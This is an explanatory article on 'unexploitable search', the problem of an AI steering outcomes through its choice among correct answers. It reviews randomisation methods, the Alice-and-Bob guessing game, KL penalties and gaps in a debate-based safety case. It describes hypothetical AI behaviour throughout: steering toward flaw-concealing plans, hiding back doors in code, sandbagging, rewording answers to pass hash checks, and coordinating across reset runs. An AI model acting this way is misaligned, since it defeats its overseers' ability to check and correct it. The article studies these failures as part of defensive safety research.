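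The argument uses unique answers to show that a puzzle has no solution. When the protocol is given two puzzles and asked to solve either one, its unique answer always solves the same one, which we can call the winner. An unsolvable puzzle never beats a solvable one. For puzzles of a given length, there is a fairly short list of solvable ones such that every solvable puzzle beats at least one puzzle on the list. (The list starts with a solvable puzzle that loses to at least half of the others, then adds one that loses to at least half of those that remain, and so on.) So a puzzle that loses to everything on the list has no solution, and the protocol provides a quick way to prove this. Theorists doubt that such quick proofs of unsolvability exist for NP-complete problems.

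The barrier applies only to protocols with a constant number of rounds. With polynomially many rounds, a prover that can solve PSPACE problems can convince the verifier that a solution to any given NP problem is the alphabetically first one.

A second debater makes this much simpler. Alice names an answer $y$, and Bob wins if he can name an acceptable answer that comes earlier in the alphabet. This is a comparative debate with alphabetical order in place of the judge's taste, so two different answers are never tied. Bob doesn't have to know about the laboratory's flaw. If the order has nothing to do with the flaw, a delaying plan comes first with probability 1/8, and Alice can't change that probability by preferring such a plan.

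However, finding the alphabetically first sound plan may be far harder than finding a sound plan. If Bob can't find a sound plan that comes before Alice's, or keeps quiet because he shares her preference, she is again free to choose among sound plans.

### When the prover has limited computing power

In *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2019) looked for unique-answer proofs in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier works much faster than anyone could solve the problem alone. They found one for linear programming, which means maximising a total under linear limits, as when a factory decides how much of each product to make. Several production plans may be equally profitable, and the proof selects the last in alphabetical order. Ignoring constants, a problem with 1,000 variables takes about 13 million steps to solve but only a million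 to check.

Another of their proofs is for the 3-SUM problem, the task of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of a million numbers, the prover takes about $10^{12}$ steps and the verifier about $10^9$.

Goemans and colleagues motivate their work with an example like that of the programmer who chose a login system he could later break into. A central authority publishes a number that everyone will use for encryption. Many numbers would work, but the authority might pick one for which it knows a secret "trapdoor" that lets it read everyone's messages. If it had to prove that its number was the canonical one, it couldn't choose a number for its trapdoor.

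Their general method builds the answer bit by bit, like the standard reduction for debate, so it needs efficient proofs of "no" as well as "yes". Both exist for linear programming. A laboratory can check that a proposed experiment is sound, but nobody has a quick way to show that no sound experiment comes before it alphabetically.

Unique answers also require a sharp boundary around $S(x)$. Suppose three borderline plans come before the first clearly sound one, and the judge could accept or reject each of the three. A persuasive model might get any of the four plans selected by arguing about which borderline ones pass, which would give it two bits of choice.

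### Why random hashes don't help

An easier way to narrow the choice is to add an arbitrary condition that the model can't predict. A hash function scrambles a text into a string of bits. The developer picks a random hash function with $k$ bits of output and accepts only answers whose hash is all zeros, which leaves about one text in $2^k$. *Unexploitable search* describes how theorists would raise $k$ until the reward drops, then use that value of $k$ to estimate how many good answers there were.

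If each of the 16 plans had only one wording, a 4-bit hash would work fairly well. On average, one plan would pass. There is a 36% chance that none would pass, and the developer would then have to draw a new hash. When at least one passed, a steering AI could propose a delaying plan only 19% of the time, down from 100%.

But a plan can be worded in many ways, and UK AISI points out that a model could reword its favourite plan until it passes. With a 4-bit hash, each wording has a 1/16 chance of passing, so this takes about 16 tries on average. Fifty tries are enough 96% of the time.

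A longer hash doesn't help, because an honest model also has to produce about $2^k$ texts before one passes. Pfau and Irving expect realistic tasks to need a $k$ in the thousands, and even $k = 100$ would require about $10^{30}$ tries. As long as the delaying plans can be worded in enough ways, the steering AI never needs more tries than the honest one.

The hash would have to cover the part of the answer that matters and ignore the rest. For the laboratory, that part might be the list of instruments and dates. UK AISI also thinks isolating the key elements is important, but the laboratory doesn't know which elements these are. The agenda also raises the problem of sandbagging. If the AI pretends to struggle at $k = 2$, the developer will stop there and leave the AI about four of the 16 plans to choose from.

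### Rewarding randomness directly

The other route is to reward the model for being unpredictable. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for the entropy $H(q)$ of the model's answers, so the model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \alpha H(q)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$, which makes all 16 sound plans equally likely. With a latent objective of weight $\lambda$, the probability becomes proportional to $e^{(R + \lambda s)/\alpha}$. Among sound plans, the AI then proposes a delaying one 14% of the time if $\lambda = \alpha/10$, 28% if $\lambda = \alpha$ and 95% if $\lambda = 5\alpha$. So the bonus deters only weak preferences.

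The bonus can't be very large, because there are usually far more wrong answers than right ones. With a million unsound plans and $\alpha = 0.1$, the best policy would propose a sound plan only 26% of the time. GFlowNets, methods that aim to sample answers in proportion to their reward, avoid this problem if wrong answers receive exactly zero reward.

Pfau and Irving see two obstacles to using such methods. Finding the best policy is intractable in most cases, so we can't infer much about a trained model from that policy's properties. A model that falls short of the best policy can also raise its entropy without becoming safer, for instance by varying the names of variables. An AI that always proposes the same delaying plan, worded at random in one of a million ways, has about 20 bits of entropy, while an AI that picks evenly among 16 plans, each with one wording, has only four.

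Even the best policy may be uniform over texts when it should be uniform over plans. The bonus applies to texts, so a plan with more wordings gets more probability. If each delaying plan contained one extra detail with 1,024 equally good versions, more than 99% of the sound texts would describe a delaying plan.

### A game of guessing

Pfau and Irving therefore propose a game to enforce the randomness, an idea they credit to the researcher David "Davidad" Dalrymple. They set themselves a modest goal, which is to keep the probability of a bad answer at or below one half. The game works as follows:

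1. Bob sees the question and chooses a classifier, a rule that labels some answers "evil". He hides it from Alice.
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If the classifier doesn't flag her answer, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob has to produce an answer that scores about as well and isn't flagged. He wins if he can, and otherwise Alice wins.

The classifier doesn't have to describe anything harmful. Bob wants to flag as many answers as he can while keeping an alternative for himself. With unlimited computing power, his best strategy is to pick one top-scoring answer at random and flag all the others. Alice then has to guess which one he spared, and her best strategy is to pick uniformly at random. If she always proposed one of the two delaying plans, Bob would learn to spare one of the other 14, and she would never win.

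Pfau and Irving conclude that at least half of her answers are good by assuming that every bad answer has a good one nearby with a similar score. This would hold if bad answers were good ones with a subtle, removable flaw. But the conclusion also requires different bad answers to have different good neighbours. If there is one clean program and 100 versions of it with a back door that look equally good, every bad program has a good neighbour, but it is the same one, so a program chosen uniformly at random is harmful 99% of the time.

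The game also becomes weaker as the number of answers grows. Suppose Bob can spare any one of $G$ groups of answers, of which $h$ are harmful, and Alice values a harmful answer at $\lambda$ times a win. To keep her from preferring the harmful groups, Bob has to spare each of them less often than each harmless group, by a margin of $\lambda$. His probabilities add up to 1, so he can do this only if

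$$\lambda \ \leq\ \frac{1}{G - h}$$

Below this limit, Alice picks every group equally often and gives a harmful answer with probability $h/G$, while above it she always gives a harmful one. The limit is 1/14, or about 0.07, for the 16 plans, and about 1/875,000 for a million programs of which an eighth are harmful. In the larger case, Alice would have almost no chance of winning however she played, so she would lose almost nothing by steering.

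Pfau and Irving suggest restricting Bob to a small set of classifiers, each of which he defines with a short prompt. The classifier flags an answer if a language model assigns it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. For example, the prompt "This plan leaves the electron microscope free" would flag plans that book the microscope. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so such differences would not affect the game. If short prompts can describe everything that matters for safety, training could converge exponentially faster than with an entropy bonus on the text. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that short prompts can distinguish every kind of harmful answer.

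### Harmful half the time

Greenblatt objected that focusing the classifiers on harm would backfire. If Bob can flag harmful answers, he can presumably also flag harmless ones by reversing the prompt. An Alice who was always harmless would then always lose, so she would have to give harmful answers about half the time, even if she otherwise wouldn't. He didn't see how to modify the game to push the rate of harmful answers towards zero.

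The formula above shows the trade-off. In the table, the harmful answers in the first three rows are the two delaying plans.

| What Bob can spare | Chance of a harmful answer | Largest $\lambda$ that the game deters |
|---|---|---|
| All delaying plans or all harmless plans | 50% | 1 |
| One of eight pairs of plans, with the delaying plans as one pair | 12.5% | 0.14 |
| One of 16 plans | 12.5% | 0.07 |
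| One of a million programs, an eighth of them harmful | 12.5% | 0.000001 |

When the classifiers single out the harm, the game deters Alice even if her preferences are strong, but it makes a harmless Alice worse. Very fine classifiers keep a harmless Alice's choice close to random, but the game then barely deters an Alice who steers.

Pfau replied that Bob prefers the finest classifiers available, only a small fraction of which would concern safety. If Alice is harmless, most of his prompts would describe ordinary features, such as whether a plan draws on a particular paper. If she is steering, he would choose prompts that few of her favourite answers satisfy. Pfau also thinks answers with many harmful properties would be visibly bad and lose reward.

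How much safety the game provides depends, he wrote, on what one asks of it. He distinguished three levels:

- **No mode collapse.** Alice's answers cover almost all the experiments that a reasonable prompt could lead to.
- **Low correlation.** Alice can't easily choose flaws that all serve the same objective across many answers, although every answer may still have some flaw.
- **High stakes.** The total probability of a harmful answer is low.

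Low correlation would be enough to guard against harm that builds up over several answers. In the earlier example, four plans together book all four instruments that could reveal the flaw, each for the same month. If each plan instead booked a random instrument for a random month of the year, about one set of four plans in 18,000 would do this by chance. Low correlation would not be enough if a single plan could delay the discovery, as in the example with 16 plans.

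The high-stakes level would require most of Bob's prompts to exclude every kind of harm, and Pfau doubted that this would hold for back doors in code. He acknowledged that this was basically Greenblatt's point. Their exchange suggests that the game might defend against coordinated harm but would be a poor defence against harm that a single answer can do.

### Staying close to what a person would write

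Greenblatt preferred to keep the model close to human behaviour. In his proposal, a person takes over an AI's answer partway through and continues it as effectively and safely as possible. A second model is trained to imitate these continuations, and training penalises the AI for departing from that model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows when the AI often writes text to which the second model assigns low probability.

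A steering AI incurs a large penalty for unusual answers and a small one for ordinary answers. If people would write a certain back door in one program in a million, the penalty for always including it is $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$, times the weight the developer gives it. If people would propose a delaying plan one time in eight, because they don't know about the flaw either, the penalty for always proposing one is only $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$, times the same weight. The method is therefore much better suited to back doors than to the laboratory's plans. It also doesn't push a harmless model towards harm, which the game can do.

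Pfau had two concerns about Greenblatt's method. The AI can't move far beyond human ability without incurring the penalty, and people have to keep supplying new continuations throughout training. He didn't want to assume either was acceptable for AI systems that do advanced research. He said he could imagine preferring the method if he had cheap access to sufficiently capable people.

The imitator may also be wrong about people. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue that an uncertain imitator gives some probability to actions the person it imitates would never take, and that a model trained by reinforcement learning will exploit this. Suppose a person would never book all the instruments at once, but the imitator has seen too few examples to be sure and puts the chance at 1%. The penalty for always booking them all is then only $\ln 100 \approx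 4.6$, whereas it would be infinite if measured against the real person. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

The imitator could even have a latent objective of its own. Greenblatt raised this worry about using an ordinary base model (one trained only to predict text) as the standard. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* also stresses that the human imitation used for such a penalty must not be malign.

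### Whether language models can randomise

The game's equilibrium requires Alice to choose at random, and language models often do this badly when asked. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares two sizes of the Llama 3.1 base model with four "aligned" versions of each, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid replies. The aligned models favoured 7, and by a standard statistical measure their answers were roughly ten times further from uniform than the base models' answers.

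West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that was given their probabilities and always searched the most likely place. A perfectly random hider would win about 86% of the time. The larger base model won 75.5% of its games, and its aligned versions won between 31.0% and 53.1%.

Newer models have the same difficulty. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. He used nine probabilities from 1% to 99% and repeated each request many times in fresh conversations. The models reasoned before answering in both conditions, and in one they could also call a tool that returned a random number. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between a letter's stated probability and how often the models chose it.

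| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Even perfect randomisation would give a gap of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others, because the number of trials was limited. A model that always chose the likelier letter, and split its choices evenly when both were equally likely, would have a gap of 15.4. Without the tool, the models did slightly worse than that.

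When the models were shown their earlier choices, their sequences became regular instead of random. In Foster's tests with equal probabilities, all 48 of Gemma's sequences of ten choices contained exactly five of each letter. Coin tosses would give about 12 such sequences. A check that only adds up deviations over a window of rounds, like the one Holland and colleagues propose, could miss this kind of pattern.

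Foster also tested whether models randomise when a game requires it. In his version of matching pennies, one player should choose each option half the time, however large the prize for one outcome. When that prize was eight times the base amount, the models without the tool chose the option with the large prize in at least 95% of their replies. In all 16 sampled replies from Gemma, the model worked out the random strategy correctly and then justified a fixed choice.

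Access to the tool helped only the models that used it. At the two larger prizes, Gemma called it in 7% of its decisions and Luna in 85%. An opponent who had learned the models' habits could still gain about 4% to 14% against four of the six, while the gains against Haiku and Luna were not distinguishable from zero. Yang (2025) found in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* that even strong models stopped randomising against weaker opponents and exploited the opponents' predictable patterns instead. Alice might therefore stop randomising if Bob is weak.

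None of these studies trained a model to randomise. Alice would train for many rounds against an opponent who punishes predictable answers, so she might learn to randomise better than a model that has only been told to. West and Potts's results at least suggest that training can change this ability, since the aligned models had lost some of it.

Even if Alice's choices looked perfectly random, they could carry an encrypted message, and Bob would have nothing to exploit. This is a reason for the laboratory to make the random draw itself. It could ask the AI for a list of different sound plans and roll a die to choose one. If the list contained all 16, the AI would have no influence over the result. If the laboratory asked for only eight, a steering AI would include both delaying plans and get one of them 25% of the time. A debate could check whether the list was complete, because Bob could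 win by naming a sound plan that Alice had left out. This approach would not work for a million programs.

No published experiment appears to have run the Alice and Bob game since Pfau and Irving proposed it in May 2025. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, another part of AISI's research agenda, proposes testing GFlowNets, maximum-entropy methods, KL penalties and diversity games on this problem, and AISI knows of no prior work that has done so. It also calls for a simple benchmark that would reveal exploitable search.

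The comments on Pfau and Irving's post describe a fairly convincing test. Researchers would first train a model to imitate code with security vulnerabilities, then train it on the game. The method would pass if the rate of vulnerable code returned to normal after a number of training steps proportional to the number of bad examples.

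## What the gap does to a safety case built on debate

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI trained by debate, to work out what a developer would have to show before relying on it. They don't think current techniques can support the argument, and they use the sketch mainly to find what is missing. One missing piece is a claim about how the AI chooses among correct answers.

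The sketch concerns a company that uses its own model for AI research. One copy of the model, the "oracle", advises staff and can't run code. Another copy, the agent, does research in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send the agent a question, and it works for a fixed period, for example 12 hours to do one to two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and staff then reset the data centre.

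Four key claims support the conclusion that the agent is safe:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate doesn't drift above a slightly larger fraction $\varepsilon$, because the company keeps debating the agent's actions and retraining it.
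4. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues summarise the second claim by calling the system "mostly honest", and define honesty as outputting correct answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this property "truthfulness". The wording matters in a safety case because a reader who learns that a system is honest may assume that it has no hidden purpose, which the four claims don't establish.

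### Why retraining doesn't help

The fourth claim holds only in a low-stakes setting. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, defined a setting as low-stakes in *Low stakes alignment* (2021) if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only the system's average behaviour over a long time matters. If the system starts to misbehave, its developers can collect more data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

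Buhl and colleagues describe low stakes in terms of $\rho$, the most harm that one decision can do, and $k$, the number of decisions between one retraining and the next. The stakes are low if $\rho k$ is small compared with the total value at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss relative to an aligned system over $T$ decisions then grows no faster than $\rho k \sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

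A reward for correctness isn't a perfect objective if some correct answers are worse than others. However often the laboratory retrains its AI, the reward gives the AI no reason to stop proposing the two delaying plans, because they receive the same reward as the other 14.

### How the fourth claim counts harm

Buhl and colleagues worry that a scheming agent might make its mistakes where human judges can't catch them, and might coordinate those mistakes as part of a plan. They can't tell where the judges fail, so they assume that every error leads to the worst possible result. They then argue that the agent can't make enough errors to cause an unacceptable outcome. Let $Z$ be the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause one. The agent is safe if it is very unlikely to take $Z$ bad actions before the data centre is reset.

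Suppose the agent gives 1,000 answers in one run, $\varepsilon$ is 1%, and effective sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent then makes about ten errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about one in five million.

Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic because, as UK AISI's alignment team points out, an advanced model could in the worst case control which cases fail. An error rate of 1% over 100 such runs allows 1,000 errors, and the model might save 30 of them for one run. Frequent retraining is supposed to prevent this by keeping the error rate low throughout.

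The calculation treats the ten errors very cautiously but places no limit on the choices behind the other 990 answers. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues say they assume the system is as misaligned as its training allows. Read literally, this covers correct answers too, since training allows any choice among them. But their calculation uses only the error rate, the retraining interval, the number of actions and $Z$. A correct answer adds nothing to the count of bad actions, whatever the system's reason for choosing it, so in practice the worst-case assumption doesn't cover correct answers.

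The omission can matter even if each choice does little harm. Let $\kappa$ be the extra harm from the worst correct answer compared with a typical one. An agent that always steers can do up to $990\kappa$ of harm through its correct answers, while ten worst-case errors do $10\rho$. The two are equal when

$$\kappa = \frac{10\rho}{990} = \frac{\rho}{99}$$

If a badly chosen correct answer does about 1% as much harm as the worst error, the correct answers can do as much total harm as the errors.

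The list of threats has the same limitation. Buhl and colleagues name research sabotage, malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre, but they work out only the first, which they describe as producing false research papers. Their examples are faked data, misleading experiments, false claims and buggy code. They don't include a true paper about a sound experiment that the agent chose for a bad reason.

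### What the design would catch

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in another footnote that their checks might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading, or framings that are worse than they could be. They write that other methods may be necessary for errors that are innocuous one by one but harmful together, and they mention their work on "unexploitable search". They also list subtle sabotage over long periods, through statements that aren't technically false, as a possible "defeater", meaning something that would undermine the safety case if true.

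Several parts of the design would reduce the risk, and the most useful is probably the debate about each of the agent's actions. One suggested question for these debates is "is this the right next action for answering this research question?", which sets a higher standard than correctness. If the judge takes "right" to mean "at least as good as any alternative", Bob can win by proposing a better action. A delaying plan could then count as an error and use up part of the 1%. If "right" means only "reasonable", all 16 plans pass. Even on the stricter reading, the judge is comparing how well actions answer the research question, and a plan that happens to occupy the wrong instrument may do that perfectly well.

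The final paper gets a more thorough check, in which a "checker" version of the model debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative relative to the original question. The company uses the paper only if it passes all $n$ debates. Repetition works well against false claims. If each debate independently exposes a false claim with probability 0.3, ten debates miss it less than 3% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a harmful choice that no debate can expose. The question about informativeness would stop the agent from submitting a paper that is true but useless, but it wouldn't cover a problem that the original question never mentioned.

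Resetting the data centre makes it harder for one run to build on another. In the earlier example, four plans together book all four instruments for the same month. Four runs that can't see each other's bookings might all choose the same month by following a fixed rule, but if each picks its instrument at random, they cover all four only 9% of the time. Covering all four would take about eight runs on average.

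However, a reset doesn't remove a preference in the model's weights. If one delaying plan is enough, every run can propose one without knowing what the others did. Buhl and colleagues note that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they share an underlying system. They suggest additional measures against suspicious correlations between outputs over long periods, but don't specify any.

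The laboratory's AI, which recommends experiments to staff, is closer to the oracle than to the agent. Buhl and colleagues say that the oracle needs its own version of the fourth claim, covering threats such as persuasion and misleading advice, but they do not write it. The company would log and monitor the oracle's conversations, and doing so might reveal a pattern if somebody knew what to look for.

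### The claim that is missing

To close the gap, a developer would need a fifth claim that the agent's choices among correct outputs, together with its tolerated errors, can't cause an unacceptable outcome. In Holland and colleagues' terms, the existing claims concern the task objective, and the new one would limit what the agent can achieve for a latent objective.

A developer could defend this claim without knowing anything about the agent's motives, by showing that the agent's choices among correct answers can't do much harm. A red team would take the agent's place, pick the most damaging correct answer to every question, and see how far this set the research back. This might work for choices such as file names or the order of routine tests. It looks much harder for the choice of experiments, since the developer wants the agent's research to influence what the developer does next.

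Alternatively, the developer could show that the agent's choices don't favour a harmful objective. UK AISI's research agenda includes the problem of proving that a system makes no "use" of its freedom, meaning that it picks arbitrarily among equally good options. Such a proof would probably depend on one of the methods for making answers random or unique, and none of these yet works for open-ended research.

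Experiments could provide weaker evidence. UK AISI's alignment team describes a general test in which a red team secretly trains misaligned goals into a model. Other researchers then apply an alignment method without knowing what the red team did, and the score depends on how much of the bad behaviour remains. For the laboratory, the red team could plant a preference for certain sound plans and count how often the model proposes them afterwards. If a model without the preference would propose them 12.5% of the time, about 200 questions are enough to detect a rise to 20% with 90% probability, using a standard one-sided test at the 5% level. This count requires knowing which plans the model was trained to prefer. A company looking for an unknown preference lacks that knowledge, so it would have to assume that a method that removes planted preferences also removes natural ones.

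The first claim already requires exploration guarantees, but they don't fill the gap. They are meant to show that the model isn't giving up much reward, and a steering model gives up none. One proposed test trains Bob further while keeping Alice fixed and checks whether her reward falls. If the judge checks only soundness, an Alice who proposes only sound plans would pass this test, because Bob has no winning reply to learn.

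Buhl and colleagues also hope for a method of finding contexts in which a model would behave differently, which might be more useful here. If the AI favoured delaying plans only until somebody told it that the flaw was already public, that would be good evidence of a motive. Nobody yet knows how to find such contexts reliably.

### When the stakes are high

In a high-stakes setting, a few bad actions can cause a catastrophe, so the fourth claim fails by definition. The third also fails, because retraining after a catastrophe comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest running debates on many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which would reduce the loss from errors. This would help with steering only if someone other than the agent chose among the candidates that passed and the agent hadn't filled the list with actions it preferred.

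In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving expect that a guarantee strong enough for high stakes would probably solve the selection problem too. That seems right if the guarantee rules out every harmful output, but one that ruled out only incorrect outputs would not solve the selection problem.

The selection problem is therefore a particular difficulty for low-stakes arguments. In these arguments, individual failures are acceptable because each one does little harm, but an agent that steers outcomes through its choice of answers does harm that accumulates from many small effects.

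### Funding and later work

UK AISI treated the problem as open from the start. Its alignment team's May 2025 agenda listed it among both the theoretical and the empirical problems arising from the debate safety case. The theoretical task is to formalise "unexploitable search", and the empirical task is to test methods on datasets that combine a task with a hidden adversarial objective.

The institute then made the problem eligible for grants through the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched on 30 July 2025. The fund's agenda for complexity theorists has a heading for unexploitable search. The first round closed on 10 September, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 42 countries and 101 were shortlisted.

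The announcement describes three of the 60 successful projects, and none is directly about choosing among correct answers, though two come fairly close. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying information design, the field the prosecutor example comes from, to the control of AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution, so that researchers can better predict which of many possible solutions training will find. Their project is about the choice among trained models, which might affect how a model chooses its answers.

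UK AISI had planned to open a second round in summer 2026. *The Alignment Project* now says that the total awarded is over £27 million and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares three authors with the safety case, describes a related problem that doesn't require a scheming AI. It argues that correct research can still lead to a wrong conclusion about whether the next AI is safe. In its example, ten papers each give evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. If all ten share an assumption about how AI systems behave, together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers.

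Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the next AI has a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper is certain to reach a favourable result if the AI is harmless but has only a 50% chance of doing so if it is scheming. Ten independent favourable papers then reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, all ten papers will be favourable whether or not the AI is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, even though none of the papers contains a mistake.

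Bowkis and colleagues think existing debate protocols can't handle this well. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, while a safety assessment has to combine uncertain results that depend on one another. An agent could select a few key papers so that there is less to combine, but they point out that the company must then trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter most.

They set deliberate sabotage aside, but an agent with a latent objective could exploit the same weakness. It could propose ten sound studies that all rely on the assumption most favourable to its successor, or pick ten such papers from a larger collection. A debate about any one of them would reach the right verdict.
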